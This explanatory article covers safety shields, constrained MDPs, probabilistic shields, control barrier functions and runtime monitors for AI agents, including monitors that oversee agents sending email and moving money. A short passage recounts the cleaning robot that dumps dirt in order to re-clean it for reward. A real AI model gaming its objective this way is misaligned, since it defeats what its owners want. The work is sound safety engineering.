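# Hard constraints and safety shields around explicitly specified agents

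## Objectives, constraints and agents whose parts have a stated meaning

A hard constraint is a condition that an artificial agent may not violate, however much violating it would increase the agent's objective. An agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and its objective is the quantity its designers built it to maximise. A shield is a program that enforces a hard constraint while the agent runs. It checks the agent's actions before they take effect and blocks or replaces those that could lead to a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) traces shields to work on reactive systems, which are software systems that respond continually to their environment. The first shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, appeared in 2018.

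A shield can surround almost any agent, but some researchers would like the agent inside it to be explicitly specified. The designers of such an agent write its goals, actions, states and reasoning steps in a language with a defined meaning, so that a person can tell what each part stands for. The more common design today is a neural network, whose goals and knowledge (if those are the right words) are implicit in numbers adjusted during training.

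### A planner that a person can read

Könighofer and colleagues model a drone delivering a parcel in a town as moving on a grid of cells, some of which hold buildings. Each cell is a state, and the actions are to fly north, east, south or west. Wind from the southwest can push the drone off course. If it heads north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p and drifts into 5B, which holds a building, with probability 1 − p. The reward adds points for reaching the target, deducts points for a collision and deducts a small amount for every step. A planner uses this description to compute which action in each cell earns the most points on average.

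Mathematicians call such a description a Markov decision process and write it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

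$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there. The state therefore has to include everything that affects the future. If the battery matters, the state must include the charge level as well as the cell the drone occupies.

In the drone model, 1 − p is the probability that the wind pushes the drone one column east, and an engineer can check it by measurement. A neural network might fly the same drone, perhaps better, but none of its parameters represents the wind. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described such networks as circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, whose principles of operation remain a mystery even to people who can examine them. The two designs can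 be combined. The Go program AlphaGo searches an explicit tree of future moves but uses neural networks to choose the branches and score the positions.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, calls the explicit approach "well-founded AI". In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he explained the term as a rigorous understanding of how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. He often compares this approach to older engineering. In the talk *AI*, Russell (2024) proposed building systems from elements that people understand, combined in ways that people understand, so that engineers can analyse the whole as they analyse a nuclear power plant or an airplane. Engineers know how a wing's metal behaves and how its joints carry load, and they derive the wing's behaviour from that, so they can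 certify it without flying it through every possible storm.

Russell favours probabilistic programming languages, in which a program is a probability model and a general-purpose algorithm draws the inferences. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which began as a model that took a few minutes to write and in operation may build internal representations with hundreds of thousands of random variables. People don't have to craft every part by hand, because an agent can learn well-defined representations from data, much as scientists have. In the same essay, Russell predicted that the field would swing back towards systems of this kind within a decade, though he admitted that many colleagues disagreed, and the field has not done so yet.

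### A price, a budget and a block

Suppose the drone's owner wants it to avoid hitting buildings. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish three approaches: design the reward to penalize collisions, add a separate cost function and limit it, or block dangerous actions at runtime.

The drone can stay on the ground, which earns nothing, or fly a route that ends in a collision one time in ten. A completed delivery earns R points. With a penalty of C points per collision, flying earns an average of 0.9R − 0.1C, so the drone flies whenever R exceeds C/9. The cost limit assigns each collision a cost of 1 and caps the expected cost at 0.05 per job. The block forbids any action with a collision risk above 0.05.

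| Value of a delivery (R) | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 10,000 | Expected cost at most 0.05 | Block above 0.05 risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stays | stays | flies half the time | stays |
| 100 | flies | stays | flies half the time | stays |
| 10,000 | flies | flies | flies half the time | stays |

A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty the owner picks, but the block holds at any reward because the calculation that decides which actions are available does not use R.

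A penalty can still work if it is large enough. An owner who knows that no delivery will ever be worth more than 1,000 points can set the penalty above 9,000. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for systems without randomness and with bounded rewards, some finite penalty is always enough to make the best controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and any larger penalty works too. But the smallest sufficient penalty depends on the dynamics, the rewards and the discount factor together, and engineers often have no way to compute it. Choosing an enormous penalty is safe in theory, but in practice it can hinder the agent's exploration or make the problem numerically ill-conditioned. The paper also points to a benchmark on which penalty methods beat algorithms designed for constraints.

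Still, people do get the number wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. Nine were described in enough detail to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score. Knox and colleagues then calculated how many kilometres per collision a car must average before each function scores driving above staying parked. None of these thresholds was higher than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, so the comparison is hardly fair to it. The designers of the others have some excuse, because a stiff penalty early in training can teach a car never to move. Knox and colleagues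 answer that designers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

The cost limit has its own formalism, the constrained Markov decision process. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on training safe agents, sets it out in the usual way, adding to the tuple a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

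where $J_c$ is the expected sum of costs, just as $J_r$ is the expected sum of rewards. Reward cannot buy its way past d, and this is a real improvement on a penalty. The limit also says what its author means. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe that a penalty coefficient sets a rate of exchange between the goal and the requirement, whereas a limit states the level that the system has to meet. Lowering the coefficient passes for routine tuning, while raising the limit is a visible change to the requirement.

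Their clearest example is a toy problem, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, exactly at the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead. The solution is then π/2 for any coefficient c below 1, which breaks the limit because sin x is 1, and 0 for any c above 1, which keeps sin x much lower than required. No value of c gives π/6. This does not contradict Massiani and colleagues, whose penalties enforce a requirement of zero failures, because a penalty large enough to prevent something entirely may exist even where no penalty would hold it at a chosen level.

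But d limits an average. In the table, the drone under a cost limit flies half its jobs and complies with the limit even though it hits about fifty buildings over a thousand jobs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature, where the limit holds down the expected cost over many runs but does not prohibit overheating in any single run. Papers also define the average differently. *SGPC* discounts costs over an unending run, so with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start, whereas *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed number of steps. A limit such as d = 0.05 is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which sum it applies to.

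A shield acts on each decision the agent makes. It uses a model of the world to determine which actions keep the risk acceptable, and the agent chooses among those. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the safety specification is independent of the agent's learning objective. This independence makes the specification a hard constraint, which stays the same however often the designers change the reward.

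### When every part works and the result is wrong

The reward itself may be misspecified, meaning that what people wrote down does not match what they wanted. Russell and Norvig (1995) give the classic case in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*. If the owner of a cleaning robot measures its success by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever robot can score well by carrying dirt into the house every morning and then removing it. The owner wanted a clean floor, but its cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of dirt.

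This failure can occur even in an agent we fully understand. *Agents* (2022), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, gives the entire program for a simple vacuum agent in three lines: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if you are on the left square, go right; otherwise, go left. We could replace those lines with a planner, let the agent dump dirt, score it by the dirt it removes, and prove every component correct. The proof would show that the planner finds the highest-scoring plan, which is to dump dirt and clean it up again, so understanding the planner better would only make us more certain that the agent will do this.

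Making an objective explicit helps somewhat in finding its flaws. Someone who reads "one point per unit of dirt removed" may spot the problem before the robot starts, which nobody can do with an objective encoded in trained weights. But people can still miss flaws in an explicit objective. The researchers who wrote the driving rewards could read their own formulas, yet it took a few lines of arithmetic from Knox and colleagues to show that most of those formulas rank a crash above a parked car. Russell argues in *If We Succeed* that there is "very little chance" of specifying objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board. Well-founded AI therefore makes an agent's behavior predictable, but whether that behavior is desirable depends on the objective.

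The Washington slides suggest a large penalty for dumping dirt. With a shield, the owner could instead forbid dumping outright, however many points it would earn. But a person still has to write that rule and decide what counts as dumping, so a hard constraint may only move the problem of the badly written objective from what to maximise to what to avoid. Russell, a prominent critic of fixed objectives, asks regulators for fixed prohibitions on a few plainly unacceptable behaviours, which suggests that such prohibitions are easier to write than objectives. However, Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model of the world. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

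The answer depends on what exactly people have to write. For the drone's shield, someone must supply all of the following:

- The rule, for instance "the drone never collides with a building or another aircraft". The shield offers no protection against harms that the rule leaves out.
- The predicates, which are the true-or-false statements that the rule uses. "Collision" has to correspond to particular states, and at runtime sensors and software have to recognise them. A shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.
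- The environment model, here the grid, the wind and the behaviour of other aircraft. Designers drop features that they judge irrelevant to safety, such as temperature, to keep the computation small.
- The risk threshold ε and the horizon h, meaning how much risk is acceptable and over how many steps. The horizon has to be finite in many random worlds, because even a tiny risk per step becomes a near certainty if the drone flies forever. In one experiment Könighofer and colleagues set h to 20 steps and gave the wind a 5% chance of displacing the drone. With ε = 0 the drone learned to take the long way round a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05 it flew between the buildings and earned more reward.
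- The fallback action, which the shield takes when no permitted action remains. Könighofer and colleagues mention braking and landing. Someone has to judge in advance that the chosen one will be tolerable wherever the drone happens to be, including over a motorway.

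## How a shield is computed and how it blocks actions

Once people have supplied the rule, the predicates and the environment model, an algorithm can compute the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents the version that later papers build on, using a hot water tank as its running example. The tank holds 100 litres. When its inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter per second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. An agent controls the valve and tries to learn which water levels save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

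### From a sentence to an automaton

All of these requirements are safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". If the tank overflows in the fortieth second, a recording of the first forty seconds proves that the rule was broken, whatever happens afterwards. "The tank eventually fills up" is a different kind of rule, because however long the tank has stayed half empty, it might still fill later. Most shields handle only safety properties, though *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends the technique to rules about what must eventually happen.

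Engineers usually write safety properties in linear temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with a few operators for time. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, the rule against overflowing is G(level < 100), and half of the rule about the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big)$$

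This formula means that if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. Another formula sets the same rule for opening, with "open" and "closed" swapped.

A program then translates the formulas into an automaton, a finite set of states connected by arrows. Each arrow is labeled with what might happen in one step, such as "valve closed, level between 1 and 99". The automaton follows the arrows as the tank runs and enters an error state as soon as the tank breaks a rule, so obeying the rules, however complicated they are, means never entering that state. The automaton's states also record when the valve last moved, because whether the agent may close the valve depends on that as well as on the water level.

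The environment model is a second automaton, which describes how the level can change while the valve is open or closed. The algorithm combines the two automata by pairing every state of one with every state of the other, which gives 602 states for the tank after some merging. If the real tank does something that is impossible in the model, the combined automaton moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the agent counts as having won for good. The shield's guarantee holds only when the environment fits the model, so the real tank may be overflowing at that moment.

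### Working backwards from the crash

The algorithm treats the combined automaton as a game between two players. One player chooses the agent's actions, and an imaginary opponent chooses everything else, such as how much water comes in. The opponent wins if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. A shield that can prevent this whatever the opponent chooses will also work when the environment isn't adversarial.

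To solve the game, the algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states, D₀, and repeatedly adds the states from which the opponent can force the game into that set:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a \text{ some response } e \text{ leads from } s \text{ into } D_i \,\}$$

The computation stops when a round adds no new states, which is called reaching a fixed point. It must eventually stop because the number of states is finite, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the time needed grows only linearly with the size of the graph. The states never added to the set form the safe region, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to a state in the safe region. In Könighofer and colleagues' drone model, cell 4A is outside the safe region because the wind can push the drone into the building at 5B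 whether it flies north or east.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a cart on a track that ends at a wall. The state (d, v) means that the cart is d cells from the wall and moving toward it at speed v. On each turn the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, up to a top speed of 3, and then the cart moves as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if d falls to 0 or below.

Round one adds (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), the states from which even braking ends in a crash on the next move. For example, a cart at (2, 3) slows to speed 2, moves two cells and hits the wall. Round two adds (3, 3), because braking leads to (1, 2), which is already in the set, and holding speed leads to a crash. Round three adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The result agrees with the formula for braking distance. A cart that brakes as hard as it can from speed v still travels (v − 1) + (v − 2)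 + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, and it is in the safe region exactly when that number is less than d.

Suppose the cart is at (6, 3). Braking leads to (4, 2), where the cart needs one more cell to stop and has four. Holding speed leads to (3, 3), where it needs three cells to stop and the wall is exactly three cells away. The shield therefore blocks holding speed, because even with full braking afterward, the cart would hit the wall two moves later. A program that only checked whether the next move causes a collision would allow this move.

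For this cart, the shield amounts to a speed limit that falls as the wall gets closer. The opponent had no choices to make in the example, so the table also includes a slippery track, where a moving cart may slide one cell further than its speed on any turn.

| Speed chosen for this move | Least distance on a dry track | Least distance on a slippery track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
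| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

Real ice might make the cart slide only once in a hundred turns, but the shield is computed as if the cart slides every time, so it permits top speed only when the cart is at least ten cells away.

The tank's shield works in much the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues report that it prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and with 2 litres per second coming in and none going out, a level of 94 would reach 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, in which 3 litres can drain away. Both thresholds follow from the rule and the model, which is an advantage over writing "don't open the valve when the tank is nearly full" and guessing what "nearly" should mean. But larger shields can't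 be summarized in two numbers, and Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often find the decisions of a computed shield about as hard to interpret as those of a learned agent.

Such a shield permits at least one action in every state of the safe region, because the algorithm removes any state where the opponent could force the game out of the region whatever the agent does. The shield also blocks only the actions it must. After any blocked action, the opponent can force a violation, so a shield that allowed the action would fail in at least one environment that fits the model.

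### Offering a list or overruling a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses each action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses from all its actions, and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. At (6, 3), a pre-shield would offer the cart's controller only "brake". If the controller chose "hold speed" there, a post-shield would replace it with "brake".

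Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the agent. It effectively removes the unsafe actions from the decision problem, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes still converges. However, the algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions, and not all algorithms can. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and cannot be modified. The difficulty is choosing a replacement action, since the safe action may have little to do with what the agent was attempting. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank actions and the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one.

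With post-shielding, designers must also decide how to reward a learning agent when the shield overrules it. If the drone chooses east and the shield sends it north, they can punish the choice of east or give it the reward earned by flying north. In the second case, the agent may keep choosing east indefinitely, because that choice is rewarded as if it were north. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

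Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training in every setting. In most experiments, however, their final policies were less safe without the shield than the policies of agents trained without one, even when training penalized blocked actions. The shielded agents had never experienced the accidents, so they had learned less about avoiding them. Training an agent with a shield and then removing it may well be worse than never using one.

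Leaving the shield on can give very good results. In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues had a drone deliver packages on a grid it shared with a second drone, which the environment model assumed was trying to hit the first. They trained one agent with a pre-shield and one without, gave both the same rewards and penalties, and averaged the results over five runs. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but only after many violations. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster. The task suited the method because the hard part was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled. On other tasks a shield can slow learning, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand its environment.

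### When no safe action exists

This assumes that the agent starts in the safe region. If someone switches on the shield when the cart is at (3, 3), every action leads to a crash, so the shield can't permit any. The safe region can also be empty. If a drone in a narrow street faces a strong enough opponent, for example, no state is safe. Könighofer and colleagues write that computing a shield is then formally impossible and the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements. That decision is for a person, who has to make it before the drone takes off because the algorithm can't produce a shield without it.

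An agent can also leave the safe region during operation if something happens that the model excluded. The shield then takes its fallback action or, if the designers prefer, allows only the least dangerous action available, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

Some designs rely on a backup controller. In the simplex architecture, engineers verify a simple backup controller and establish the region in which it keeps the system safe. An advanced controller runs the system until the system is about to leave that region, and then the backup takes over. Model predictive shielding similarly checks at each step whether the backup could still bring the system to a safe state within k steps if it took over after the next action. These designs don't require solving a game, but *Online Shielding* notes that they interfere more, because they impose one particular action where a shield lets the agent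 choose any safe one. For the cart, a backup controller that brakes fully is enough to find the same boundary, because full braking works from every state in the safe region.

Shields that check rules directly, without solving a game first, can run out of permitted actions in a less obvious way. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) added such a shield to a simulated robot that used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light, to navigate among unknown obstacles. To test the shield with a bad agent, they withheld the lidar data from one robot's controller. Without the shield, this robot crashed in 78% of runs. With the shield, which still had the lidar data, it never crashed but reached its target in only 40% of runs. In many of the others, it rocked back and forth until time ran out.

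A second rule therefore forbids the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a certain window of time. This rule can conflict with the rule against collisions. If the shield sorts actions into a few coarse categories and tracks the last hundred moves, the robot may use up every action that doesn't lead into an obstacle. In one such configuration, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. In another, with finer categories, this never happened in 500 episodes, so an engineer might reasonably have approved it.

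Kim and colleagues also ran a realizability check on each configuration. Passing this pre-deployment check proves that some action will satisfy all the rules, whatever the sensors report and whatever the robot has done so far. The configuration with the perfect test record failed the check. With rules that passed, the robot without lidar data reached its target in 47% of runs, and in 69% when the shield chose the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. About 1% of these runs ended in collisions, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of lidar beams.

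### Limiting risk instead of excluding it

Treating the environment as an opponent is often too pessimistic. If sensors occasionally fail, for example, an opponent that controls them can make them fail at every step, which leaves no safe region. A probabilistic shield instead uses the actual probabilities and lets the agent take some risk.

Besides the horizon h and the risk threshold ε, the shield needs to know, for every state s, the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps that any behaviour can achieve. Call it $x_h(s)$. It equals 1 if s is unsafe, and for every other state $x_0(s) = 0$ and

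$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

This dynamic program computes the values for one step, uses them to get the values for two steps, and so on up to h. The sum for an action a is the risk of taking a now and then behaving as safely as possible for the remaining steps. The shield permits a if this risk is at most ε. For the drone at 4A, flying east always ends in a building, and flying north does so immediately with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.95, flying north has a risk of at least 0.05, so a shield with ε = 0.03 blocks it.

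If the horizon is too short, the shield can let the agent reach a state where no action is safe. If the cart at (6, 3) holds its speed, it reaches (3, 3) after one move. Even if it then brakes, it reaches (1, 2) after the second move and hits the wall on the third. With h = 2, holding speed at (6, 3) has a risk of 0, so the shield permits it, but at (3, 3) every action has a risk of 1. With h = 3, the shield blocks holding speed at (6, 3). Three steps are enough for a cart with a top speed of 3, but an oil tanker would need a far longer horizon, and longer horizons take longer to compute.

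*Online Shielding* sets the threshold relative to the safest action available, so the shield always permits at least one action, though even that action may be very dangerous. The paper's main purpose is to save computation. An ordinary shield evaluates every state in advance, and the number of states grows exponentially as designers add features to the model. An online shield evaluates only the states that the agent might reach soon, and does so between the agent's decisions. For example, it can calculate which turns are safe while a service robot travels down a corridor. If the calculation isn't finished when the robot reaches the end, the robot has to be able to wait.

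The second drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the experiment with the 5% wind described earlier, used a probabilistic pre-shield with ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Each cell of the grid had its own wind direction. An agent trained without a shield learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the walls. The agents with ε at 0.03 and 0.05 took nearly the same route but kept slightly further from the buildings. They learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the agent with ε at 0. Violations during training fell as ε fell. On this one small grid, allowing a little risk improved performance a lot while reducing safety only slightly.

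### Why small risks add up

The threshold ε limits the risk that the shield calculates at each step, not the total risk over the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that makes four decisions in a row. Each time, it can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total probability of harm over the four steps to 0.1, so the agent may take B only once.

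At the first decision, the shield calculates that the agent could take B now and A three times afterwards, for a total risk of 0.1. It permits B. If no harm results, the agent arrives at the second decision, where the same calculation gives 0.1 again, because the risk that it has already survived no longer counts. The shield permits B there too, and at the third and fourth decisions. An agent that takes B every time causes harm with probability

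$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

which is more than three times the limit. After twenty such decisions the probability would be about 0.88.

Könighofer and colleagues deliberately chose this kind of shield over one that blocks B if the agent has already used it. They object that such controllers are hard to compute, tend to be overly cautious and restrict an agent for past risks even when those risks did no harm. Their objection is reasonable when considering only the agent's situation at a given moment. But the owner asked for a limit of 0.1 and got 0.34, and if B earns more reward than A, a competent learner will take B every time.

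In the four-step example, it is enough for a shield to track the risks the agent has taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines an "optimistic" shield that keeps a running total of the extra risk taken so far, weighting each risk by the probability of reaching the point where the agent took it. Taking B once brings the total to 0.1, which is allowed. A second B would bring it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield blocks it.

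Heck and colleagues also prove that for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a drone down one of two streets, each with a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the owner accepts a total crash probability of 0.5. A drone that would take the shortcut in only one of the streets is within the limit, but one that would take it whichever street it was sent down is certain to crash. When a drone heads for the shortcut in the left street, the shield has to allow or block it with no information about what the drone would have done in the right street. Allowing the shortcut in both streets lets through the drone that always crashes, while blocking it in either one interferes with a drone that was within the limit. With a limit of exactly 0, the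 shield from the two-player game enforces the limit without interfering with any acceptable policy.

Designers therefore have to give something up. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in the other street, so it never interferes with an acceptable policy but lets the reckless drone crash. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the other street and so enforces the limit, but in the experiments it permitted only the actions that a shield with no tolerance for risk would. Other shields fall in between by fixing in advance where the agent may take risks, for instance only in the left street. Heck and colleagues build these shields gradually from records of what the agent tries to do, adding an exception whenever the total risk stays within the limit. The resulting shields were safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic one, but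 they can require many records. They can also be updated only between runs, because an update during a run would break the guarantee.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get a strict guarantee by making the agent itself declare how it will divide up the risk. They add a number q to each state, which works as a budget. It is the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still incur. At the start, q equals the overall limit p. Whenever the agent chooses an action a, it also has to assign a new budget α(s′) to every state s′ that might come next, subject to two conditions:

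$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Under the first condition, the new budgets, averaged over the possible outcomes, can't exceed the old one. In the second, β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest probability of harm that any behaviour can achieve from s′. This condition stops the agent from assigning a state a budget it couldn't keep to. An unsafe state has β = 1, so the agent must give it a budget of 1.

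In the four-step example, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it takes B, it must assign 1 to the harmful outcome, which has probability 0.1, and some budget q′ to the other outcome. The first condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.1, so q′ must be 0 and the agent can only take A from then on. With a starting budget of 0.2, it could take B twice, for a total risk of 0.19, but not three times. In the two-street example, the drone has to split its budget before the coin lands. It can assign 1 to the left street and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the shield in the proof lacked information about what the agent may do in the other street, and the declaration provides it.

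Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses its action from the current state and budget keeps the total probability of harm at or below p, over an unlimited horizon. This guarantee holds even for a badly trained policy, so it also applies during training. They also prove that the best policy under the shield earns nearly as much reward as the best of all safe policies, and that the gap closes as β becomes more accurate. The bound must not be too low. The usual way to compute such probabilities approaches them from below, so stopping early gives values that are too low. The researchers therefore used a method that approaches them from both above and below.

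In experiments on several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states, the shielded agent stayed within its limits throughout and earned more reward than two standard algorithms for constrained problems. It sometimes learned much more slowly than an agent that ignored safety, because the budget makes the problem larger and the safe routes were harder to find. The guarantee requires designers to know the probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025), a follow-up, drops this requirement and learns to estimate the risk instead, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the theory mostly covers environments without randomness.

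### Continuous motion

Real carts don't move in whole cells. Their positions and speeds vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to work through. Control engineers have a counterpart to the shield for such systems, the control barrier function. They describe the system by an equation $\dot{x} = f(x) + G(x)u$, where x is the state, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change and u is the control input, such as the force on the brakes. Then they look for a smooth function b(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary, and that satisfies

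$$\sup_{u \in U} \nabla b(x)^\top \big(f(x) + G(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(b(x))$$

The left side is the greatest rate at which any available control can make b grow, and the right side is the fastest rate at which b may shrink. Because α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often multiplication by a constant, the permitted rate of approach falls to zero at the boundary. The system can get arbitrarily close to the boundary, but it has to slow down as it approaches.

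The filter that enforces this works like a post-shield. In *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the filter takes the agent's proposed control and finds the nearest one that keeps b from shrinking too fast. If the proposed control already does this, the filter leaves it unchanged. As a result, a system that starts inside the region stays inside.

For a continuous cart with a maximum braking rate of 1, a suitable function is b = d − v²/2, the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. The inequality limits the acceleration u to at most αb/v − 1. At d = 6 and v = 3, b is 1.5. With α = 1 the cart has to brake at half strength or harder, and with α = 2 it may still hold its speed. Both settings keep it from hitting the wall, so α only determines how early the braking starts.

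Setting b = d would fail, even though the owner only cares about not touching the wall, because a fast cart close to the wall has a positive d and will crash anyway. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) points out that it is usually impossible to keep a system inside the whole set of acceptable states, so engineers have to find a smaller set that it never needs to leave. This smaller set corresponds to the safe region in the two-player game.

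The filter can also have no valid control to choose, because the safety conditions require more than the motors or brakes can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases and, for systems with linear equations, derives tests that engineers can run beforehand to establish where they cannot occur. Where such a test isn't available, the filter needs a fallback for when it finds no solution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists this requirement alongside up-to-date estimates of the system's state.

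## Which rules can be enforced, and what an explicit agent adds

Nearly every rule so far has been a safety property, for a mathematical reason. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that monitors that follow a program step by step, and halt it when its next step would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Firewalls and operating system file access controls work this way. Such a monitor has only the record of one run up to the present, so when it halts the program, that finite record must be enough to establish the violation.

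### Two rules that a halting monitor cannot enforce

"Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, for the same reason that "the tank eventually fills up" is not. If a monitor halted a program that had not answered for an hour, the customer would never get an answer. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid an online seller, a monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service. But it can't make the program deliver, because the program may stop.

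The rule "the program reveals nothing about the secret" falls outside the enforceable rules for a different reason. Suppose a program reads a secret number and publishes a 7. Whether the 7 reveals anything about the secret depends on what the program would have published with a different secret, and that run never took place. Designers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send no messages after reading a file". This rule is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless messages. It works only if someone has listed every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be deep inside the system.

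There are also a few safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property because an eleven-second wait proves a violation, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. Physical agents have the same problem. If a monitor halts the cart's controller one move before the wall, the cart keeps rolling, so its shield has to step in earlier. Software monitors often need to look only one step ahead because doing nothing is usually safe for software.

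### What a monitor gains by changing actions

Schneider notes that letting a monitor swap a forbidden step for an acceptable one makes no real difference to which rules it can enforce. A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and release them later, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). One such rule is that a program which does anything must eventually record an audit. The monitor intercepts each action and responds as though it had happened, but carries out the whole batch only when the program records the audit. If the program never does, nothing has happened in the outside world, so the rule still holds. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

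The trick works only if there are moments when everything the program has done so far satisfies the rule. Consider the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. If there is only one file, the monitor can hold back each opening and release it together with the closing. But with two files, a program that obeys the rule might always open one before closing the other, and the monitor would wait forever for a moment when both are closed.

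Many actions also can't be held back. An email, for example, has to reach its recipient before a reply can arrive. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analysed monitors for AI agents that send email and move money, where the monitor must decide before each irreversible action. Such a monitor can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows the payment, it can't retract it when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it may obstruct an agent that was going to confirm. Ray proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. Letting them substitute actions doesn't enable them to enforce any more rules, although it can make them less obstructive. They can still enforce many useful rules, such as a daily limit on transfers to each recipient or "send nothing after the user withdraws permission".

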